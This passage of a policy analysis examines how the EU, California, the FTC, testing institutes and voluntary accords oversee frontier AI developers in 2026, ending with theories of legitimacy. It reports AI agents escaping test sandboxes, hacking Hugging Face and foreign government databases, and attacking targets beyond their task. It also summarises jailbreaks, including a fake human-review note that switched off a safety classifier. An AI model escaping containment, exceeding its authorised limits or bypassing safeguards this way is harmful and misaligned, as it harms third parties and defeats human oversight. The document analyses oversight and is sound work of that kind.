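The EU has so far enforced the AI Act from the bottom of the pyramid. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach during the earlier year of informal dialogues as very cooperative. He saw it from the providers' side, as a lawyer whose firm represents them.

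The formal requests followed in late August 2026, on 29 August according to Mondaq and 24 August according to Mätzler. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler writes as a representative of the companies that the Office supervises and 29 August was a Saturday. If he is right, the Office left its new powers unused for about three weeks rather than four.

The accounts also seem to conflict on whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", whereas Mondaq describes them as legally binding. EU law often distinguishes a simple request, which a company may ignore, from a request made by formal decision, which it must answer. Mondaq explains that the AI Act makes this distinction for certain AI systems that the Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own model. A company that chooses to answer a simple request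 about such a system still risks a fine if it misleads the Office.

But these letters went to providers of models, and requests to them fall under Article 91, which makes no such distinction. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring an Article 91 request as well as for answering it falsely. Both accounts can therefore be right, because the letters had "simple" in the title and the recipients still had a duty to answer. The title could still help a provider that stayed silent, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches and the provider could say it had honestly thought the request was optional.

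The choice of recipients fits Ayres and Braithwaite's theory well. Despite having the chance to talk, the more than 30 companies that received binding demands for information about training data had not taken part in the informal dialogues, Mondaq notes. The Office sent questions about safety to a different group, chosen for the capability of its models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology policy, has described this group as the largest companies. The Office asked them how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release.

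Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that these companies had replied and that the Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Deterrence theory predicts that they would reply, but gives less reason to expect full replies. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission knows once the deadline passes, so p is high. The Commission may never find out if a provider replies but leaves out an incident. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected value of the $600 million fine in the example above is $30 million. A developer that considered only the fine would therefore answer every letter on time but disclose only as much as it needed to defend its reply.

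In early November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. A Commission spokesperson said it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to a news report summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

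Virkkunen said the Commission had to ask because, although the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, it still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she said the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She did not accuse them of hiding anything. Her explanation is plausible, given that OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Fines have a limited deterrent effect here because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, though they could give it a reason to look harder.

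No order or fine against a model provider under the AI Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. The AI Office was plainly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the everyday sense, as Euronews had reported, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that the Commission had begun formal proceedings. In Lisbon, Virkkunen spoke of opening investigations as something the Commission could still do, and said that requests for information always come first. By "investigations" she seems to have meant formal proceedings.

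Some campaigners think this is too slow. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, The Future Society, two other organizations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build its own capacity to verify providers' declarations, because the most demanding duties currently depend on them.

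But three months is not long for the Commission. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At that pace, a fine for a breach in August 2026 might arrive in late 2028. For now, a better test is whether the AI Office evaluates a model itself, which is the next step up. It can do so if a provider's answers are insufficient, and Virkkunen's remarks suggest that answers about incidents were insufficient, at least until November. If the Office keeps sending questions instead, providers will reasonably conclude that an incomplete answer leads only to more questions.

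The Office may also discover breaches without relying on the developer to report them. According to Mätzler, it has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. Businesses that build products on a model also have a statutory right to complain about its provider, according to Mondaq, and a well-supported complaint can be the basis for an inquiry. These businesses see how the model behaves in their products but would rarely know about an escape during internal testing, whereas the developer's employees might.

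### California v. OpenAI

California went to court much sooner than the EU is likely to impose a fine. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA. IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October, but Bonta's office announced it at the end of September. He sued OpenAI about seven weeks later, on 16 November. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

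The suit followed a dispute over information. California complains that OpenAI gave thin answers to its subpoenas and refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) summarizes this as a charge of repeated obstruction. OpenAI had said in the autumn that it looked forward to continuing to work with the office and would provide information about the incident. Both accounts could be sincere, because a company can regard sending documents as cooperation while the state regards the same documents as useless.

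When a company answers a subpoena badly, a state attorney general can ask a judge to enforce it. California's lawsuit may achieve more, and is partly a way to obtain evidence that the subpoena did not produce. Once a case is under way, each side can normally demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and the judge can punish a party that withholds evidence. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reports. Current or former OpenAI employees are the people most likely to have any.

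OpenAI itself reported the best-known figure in the case, more than 80 losses of control. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, although Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could suggest 80 similar attacks. A loss of control might mean that an agent broke into another company's servers or that it opened a file it was not supposed to touch. Without the details that California says it lacks, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the 80 were serious.

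OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI points to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards. The claim that the problem is general has some support. Johnson notes that METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This is a weak legal defence, since a company can't usually excuse an unsafe practice by showing that its competitors share it. It is a better argument against relying on lawsuits, because a court order would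 bind OpenAI and leave its competitors free to continue.

California's case rests on two old bodies of law. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure sandboxes under close monitoring, but failed to follow its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that such statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any customer lost money because of them.

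A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with the rights or safety of a community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory filling a town with smoke. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who uses a networked computer, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. The state's case is stronger if OpenAI could have foreseen the harm, and *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

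Courts have applied nuisance law broadly before. California courts held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. Other courts have been more cautious, and in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. OpenAI will probably argue that a risk to computer users in general is too diffuse to count as a nuisance. The state may answer that the agents have already broken into other people's systems.

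California did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, its law on frontier AI. The caption of the Attorney General's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the section of the Civil Code on stopping public nuisances. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a breach of almost any other statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's alleged breach of its own internal policies could violate the SB 53 duty to follow a published safety framework, but only if those policies were part of that framework.

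The obvious reason for relying on older law is that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now calls that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. But in August, Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quoted the company as wanting the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". An amendment would help in future cases but would probably come too late for this one, because courts rarely apply new penalties to past conduct.

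The remedies may have mattered just as much. Under the older laws, the state is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, return money it acquired unfairly and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An order could require monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The coalition of states had made a similar request in its letter over the summer, calling on OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the breach until the company could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Unlike that request, a court order would be legally binding on OpenAI.

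The $2,500 penalties could add up to a trivial or an enormous sum, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total is $400,000, or about three minutes' revenue for the developer in the earlier example. But the court might count a misleading statement once for each person it reached. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted misleading communications individually, and the company had to pay about $302 million. If a million Californians had each received a misleading assurance from OpenAI, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. A judge can set a much lower amount per violation, and surely would in that case.

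The penalties are hard to predict, so a court order is the more reliable deterrent. The state's immediate difficulty is getting evidence. A judge writing an order on safe testing needs to know how the tests work and why the earlier safeguards failed, and most of the people who know this work for OpenAI. Bonta's office anticipated part of the problem a year earlier. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes his plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Such staff can write more precise questions and recognize poor answers, but they still depend on the court to obtain better ones.

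### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission's industry-wide probe is harder to assess, because the agency normally keeps its investigations confidential. The probe has produced no publicly known complaint, order or fine. If a company refuses to hand over evidence, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce its demand. The agency therefore has roughly the same tools for gathering evidence as California, but its reach is national and it can compare several developers' answers.

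The probe is likely to slow down at the next step. A first deception usually leads to an order rather than a fine, so F starts close to zero and becomes substantial only if the company breaks the order, as Facebook did. A developer not already under an order would lose little money by misleading the public once, although the resulting order would somewhat limit its freedom.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, which gives both the agency and California something new to enforce. Reuters reports that OpenAI promised in the framework to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The promise is voluntary but fairly specific. If OpenAI withheld an incident that the framework covers, the promise might count as a deceptive statement, provided the agency could show that it mattered to customers.

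Whether the agency would act depends partly on politics. In December 2025 it set aside a year-old order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that might burden AI innovation. The order concerned fake product reviews, not safety, but developers will have noticed that even a final order can be set aside when the government's priorities change.

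### The Australian case

An overseer can fail to use its powers because it doesn't know that anything has happened. IBTimes UK reports that California alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. The California Attorney General's Office refers to attacks on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information, and this is apparently one of them. Like the others, the allegation is untested, and California's lawyers are not responsible for Australian health data.

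Australia's privacy regulator can demand information and ask a court to impose large penalties, and it could argue that OpenAI, which does business in the country, had collected personal data unlawfully. But Australian law requires the organization that holds the data to report a breach, so a government agency that has not noticed an intrusion can't report it. The intruder may know more about the breach than anyone but has no similar duty.

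The state's complaint suggests that this gap lasted a while. It lists the attacks on foreign databases among those that OpenAI and others identified after the Hugging Face attack, which ended on 13 July. If the Australian access was one of these, at least two weeks passed before anyone could have warned Canberra. Such delays seem common. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months after they occurred, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

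Australia also cannot rely on other governments' reporting rules, because neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to tell a foreign government that its agents have entered that government's database. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes, Virkkunen has warned that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur, and the EU is raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. OpenAI says that it notified the organizations its agents affected. Until governments agree on firmer reporting rules, a country in Australia's position depends on the developer to notice the intrusion and decide how soon to report it.

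## Influence without legal power

No law lets government testing institutes or private evaluators demand anything from a developer, so they depend on developers even more than Australia did. They may still change what developers do.

### Measuring influence

Measuring an overseer's influence requires estimating what the developer would have done without it. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June, but an outside tester finds a flaw and the model comes out on 15 June. If the developer's own staff would have found the flaw anyway and moved the release to 12 June, the tester caused only three days of the two-week delay.

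Nobody can observe that second date, so it is easy to give an overseer too much credit for a change the developer may have wanted anyway. A company that was already tightening its security can announce the improvement after an outside tester's report and appear to be responding to it. This also makes the tester look effective, so neither has much reason to correct the impression.

A developer may also pick an overseer that it expects to agree with it. Suppose one tester recommends a delay for half the models it tests and another for one in ten. A developer that hires the second and follows every recommendation complies perfectly, but by choosing that tester it avoided most of the influence that oversight could have had.

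A developer that appears to follow outside advice is sometimes responding to a law that has yet to take effect. If a developer appoints an auditor shortly before the Illinois audit requirement begins and credits researchers who had long recommended doing so, the Illinois legislature probably had most of the influence, unless those researchers helped get the law passed.

An overseer can also get too little credit. If a developer quietly drops a risky feature because it expects a bad report, there is no public evidence of the overseer's influence. Still, a claim of influence is more believable if the developer did not know about the problem beforehand, or if it gave up something valuable to fix it.

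### How a body without powers can move a developer

The simplest way to influence a developer is to tell it something it doesn't know. Government testers can draw on intelligence work and other fields in which AI companies have less experience. A developer that learns of a weakness in its defences usually wants to fix it, so the tester doesn't have to change the developer's aims.

Publishing a finding can push a reluctant developer to act, because customers and journalists will read it. But a tester with early access often needs the developer's permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviews and approves its outside assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. Being able to hold back a report reduces the pressure on the developer.

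A respected tester also lends a developer credibility, as the UK AI Security Institute did when OpenAI cited its results in July. Such a tester can threaten to stop, but the threat is weak if the developer can easily find another respected tester.

An overseer's findings can also help people with more leverage than the overseer. Employees can cite the findings when they object to a release, and investors can ask why the company ignored the findings. Legislators can use them to justify a new law, and a developer may change its practices in the hope of avoiding one.

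### The testing institutes' record

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI provide the best test of these ideas, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of what they changed after the two bodies tested their systems.

The institutes' access rests on agreements that the companies are free to end. The US agreements were memoranda of understanding, which usually record the parties' intentions without creating duties a court would enforce. They gave the US institute access to each company's new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

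OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but its team then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

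OpenAI presumably already wanted a secure product, so CAISI influenced the company by telling it about flaws it didn't know it had. The size of that influence depends on how much longer OpenAI would otherwise have taken to find the flaws itself or learn of them from a criminal. It could have been a day or a year, but a long delay seems more likely because the attack was hard to construct.

The British institute's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. It looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work for almost any harmful request. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models without some of the usual safeguards, and let them read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of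 vulnerabilities, some of which led OpenAI to change its software or retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. OpenAI says that by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

Anthropic made a larger change after government testers attacked several versions of its "constitutional classifiers", which screen conversations for attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers could bypass the screening completely with a false note saying a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability. This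 is better evidence of influence than a quick patch, because redesigning a system takes more work.

Neither company mentions delaying a release because of these findings, and there appears to be no public case of either institute causing a delay. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August, while the British institute's work was under way. The institutes may not have wanted a delay. The AI Security Institute says this work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their security.

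Almost all the evidence comes from the companies. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements that followed from its work. Developers have a reason to present themselves as responsive, but a company is unlikely to invent the embarrassing fact that a false note could switch off its screening, so the findings are probably accurate. It is less certain how much the institutes contributed to the fixes.

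A private review was better documented than the institutes' work. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them, and asked outside assessors to criticize its method. OpenAI says it changed the method in response. It listed the recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The rejections are useful evidence because they show where the company overruled the assessors. The 2025 accounts of the institutes' work don't list which recommendations were adopted or rejected.

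The agreements also appear easy to interrupt. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when Kelly wrote. If the report is right, a request from a foreign government was enough to stop the UK from testing the models before release, and the UK had no legal right to demand access.

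CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, the center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will soften the center's findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could give it more weight.

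Some of CAISI's joint work still reaches the public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the center. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified that a question could have a harmful use. But a developer that ignores a confidential warning from CAISI now has little reason to worry that the center will tell the public.

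In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits the two institutes with "concrete improvements" to its systems and calls for a strengthened CAISI. This suggests that OpenAI finds the testing useful, though a company can also benefit from the endorsement of a tester that has no power to stop it.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to establish a more formal kind of voluntary testing (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It told officials to design, within 60 days, a framework under which developers could submit models for review before release.

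The process begins when a developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold using classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The government can also help choose those partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. CAISI has a small formal role, because the order only requires officials to consult the Commerce Department through NIST.

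The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. It also doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. If the NSA found that a model could break into power stations, nothing in the order would stop the developer from releasing it. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

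The White House had finalized the framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had not released the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*). Because the tests are also classified, an outsider would struggle to find out whether a developer had taken part, let alone whether it had ignored the results.

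Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that although the order is voluntary in form, it builds significant institutions for reviewing models. A later government could make the same review compulsory without starting again. The current government also has other legal powers over developers, and it used one ten days after Trump signed the order.

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June. According to Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?*, officials learned of a way around the model's safeguards and reportedly asked Anthropic to fix it, but the company disputed how serious the problem was. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not quickly check the nationality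 of millions of users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Fable 5 became available again on 1 July (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the misuse that had worried officials. It had also agreed to work more closely with US agencies on testing future models before release, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*.

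The government made a request and then, within days, gave an order over the same problem, which makes this case unusually good evidence about influence. If the reports are right, the request led to an argument, while the order led to a worldwide shutdown. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly helped bring the matter to the government's attention. Its concern may therefore have mattered a good deal, but only because the government had the power to act on it.

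The voluntary framework did not exist when the model launched. A 30-day review might have found the weakness before the launch and prevented the shutdown. But the shutdown also makes the framework harder to judge, because every developer now knows what the government can do to a model after release. A company that volunteers its next model for testing may be trying to avoid another directive, in which case the testers' influence comes partly from another body's legal power.

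### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical harm. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
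2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that the Accord leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law "over time". A signatory that never appoints an auditor breaks a promise, and the most likely legal route against it is the law on deceptive business practices.

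On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The Force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. El Cronista found nothing in the published material that gives the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. A month later, according to La Nación, the administration had still not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their commitments. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate misleading promises, but it had that power before the Force existed.

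For some signatories, the Accord probably changed little. Crowell & Moring points out that many developers already had internal safety teams, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised earlier in September to admit embedded evaluators. Signatories covered by the Illinois law will need yearly outside audits from January 2028 anyway, so the Accord could at most bring those audits forward by about 15 months and widen what they cover. The Accord's influence would be clear if a company with no outside auditor and no plans for one appointed one well before 2028.

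The Accord could also reduce oversight if it makes legislation seem unnecessary. El Cronista reports that Trump has presented it as industry self-regulation and has ruled out federal AI regulation. Some industry leaders had been asking Washington for such regulation.

### A dropped pledge and several pauses

A developer's own safety policy can restrain it without any overseer. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under this version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

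The revision removed the pledge to pause in close races, where a developer would lose the most by keeping it and was always most likely to regret it. A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops and its competitors do not, a less careful company may release an equally dangerous model a few weeks later. No overseer prevented the change, and even SB 53 lets developers rewrite their own frameworks.

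A few months later, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success. Anthropic was still planning an independent review by METR when it published this, so the review's findings can't have caused the changes.

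OpenAI's pauses were larger. After the Hugging Face attack, it imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause of training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

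OpenAI had its own reasons for both pauses. A company whose agents have just attacked someone else's servers can hardly be sure that its own servers are safe, and it may be liable for the next attack. The letter from the 15 states might have influenced the August pause, but no public evidence connects the two. The case for Hugging Face's influence is stronger, because its public account of the attack made it much harder for OpenAI to deal with the problem quietly. If the Associated Press is right about September, the US government may also have had some influence, though more as a victim than as an overseer.

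The most expensive decision may have been to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. The UK AI Security Institute had found a similar weakness in the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

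On the public evidence, the British institute may have had no influence on OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, or a good deal, and only OpenAI's internal records could narrow that down. The reported reason for the decision was OpenAI's own testing. The institute published its results on the same day that news of the shelving broke, and OpenAI had begun releasing the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The institute's results may nevertheless have taught OpenAI what to look for.

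These decisions are evidence that developers sometimes make serious sacrifices for safety without a legal order. They are weaker evidence that overseers can bring about such sacrifices, because nearly all of the decisions followed trouble that the companies' own agents had caused. The companies also decided how long to pause. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it did not need anyone else to agree.

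### The case for and against voluntary arrangements

Supporters of voluntary arrangements can point to their speed. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report, whereas a regulator may need weeks just to get an answer to an information request. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of voluntary arrangements, because OpenAI wanted to fix the flaws, while companies often don't want to answer regulators.

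They also argue that trust gives testers better access. Anthropic shared documents about known weaknesses and showed testers in real time how its classifiers scored each attack. Anthropic says this access, together with repeated testing, helped them find more complex flaws. A company that expected a fine for every flaw might share less. Many of the people who can find such flaws work in government, so a developer gains expertise it could not easily hire.

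Legal powers do not prevent cooperation. The EU AI Office has such powers and still prefers informal talks. The successes of CAISI and the British institute show that cooperation is useful when a developer and its overseer want the same thing, but not that a regulator with legal powers in reserve would have learned less.

The main argument against voluntary arrangements is that they tend to lapse when they become burdensome. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in the situation where pausing would hurt it most, and reportedly disputed the government's concerns about Fable 5 until it received an order. The British institute reportedly lost early access to new models when the White House objected. The developer did not need to break a law in any of these cases.

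Competitors that agree to slow down together can also look like a cartel. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A law that required every developer to wait would largely avoid this problem.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed such a law in a bill introduced in November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. But the bill would let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so even a compulsory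 review would have little effect if the NSA could not finish it in time.

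## What makes an overseer legitimate

Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA the legal power to delay new models. Whether the NSA should have that power, or some other body has a better claim to it, is a question about legitimacy. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, opens with two questions that match the two senses of "legitimacy": why do people put up with others' power over them, and should they?

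An overseer has normative legitimacy if it is actually entitled to be obeyed or relied on, and sociological legitimacy if people believe it is. A man who puts on a yellow vest and collects fees in a public car park has sociological legitimacy for as long as drivers believe him, but he has no right to the money. A genuine attendant whom every driver takes for a fraud has only normative legitimacy.

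Disputes about legitimacy are usually normative. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) points out that people who argue over the World Trade Organization disagree about whether it has the right to rule, not about how many people think it does. The same is true of AI oversight, so a survey showing that most engineers trust METR would be weak evidence that METR should decide anything.

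Authority can also be practical or epistemic. A health inspector who orders a kitchen to close has practical authority, because the cook has a duty to obey even if she thinks the inspector is wrong. A food scientist eating there who correctly recognizes that the chicken is dangerous has only epistemic authority. The cook would be foolish not to believe him and reckless to keep serving the chicken, but she would not be disobeying him.

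According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the philosopher Joseph Raz explained the difference by saying that a legitimate authority's order replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. The inspector's order decides the matter for the cook, whereas the scientist's warning is one more thing for her to consider. METR is in the scientist's position when it reports that a model can carry out long cyber operations.

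### The proposed grounds

Legal authorisation is the most obvious ground for an overseer's legitimacy. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished three reasons why people accept a ruler: tradition, the ruler's charisma and trust in legality. Most people who pay a tax inspector do so because the law appointed her. But Weber was describing what people believe, not whether they are right, and a dictatorship can appoint its censors by valid law. Buchanan and Keohane similarly doubt that the consent of states can make an international institution legitimate by itself, because many states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. Legality therefore seems to carry moral weight mainly when the lawmaker had a right to make the law.

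Legitimacy usually comes from democracy. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into two parts. "Input" legitimacy comes from citizens' control over decisions, for example through elections, and "output" legitimacy comes from solving citizens' problems. A central bank has little input legitimacy because the public doesn't elect its governor, but it can have a good deal of output legitimacy if it keeps prices stable.

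It is hard to base an AI overseer's legitimacy on its output, because success would mostly consist of disasters that didn't happen. After ten years without a disaster, an overseer might have been excellent or merely lucky, and luck is not enough for legitimacy. *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter, 2019) shows this with the example of a flight attendant in an emergency. If he panics and shouts random instructions that happen to empty the plane, the passengers are lucky, but he lacks legitimate authority over them because he doesn't know what he is doing.

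Vivien Schmidt, another scholar of the EU, added "throughput" to Scharpf's pair in a 2013 article, meaning the quality of what happens between the election and the result, including whether officials explain themselves and consult the people affected. The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied a similar idea by asking people what makes them feel that an authority has treated them fairly. They tend to care about having a chance to speak, and about whether the official seems neutral and respectful. Tyler's findings concern perceptions, so a charming but biased inspector might seem fair to the people he interviewed and still do badly by Schmidt's criteria, which apply to the institution itself.

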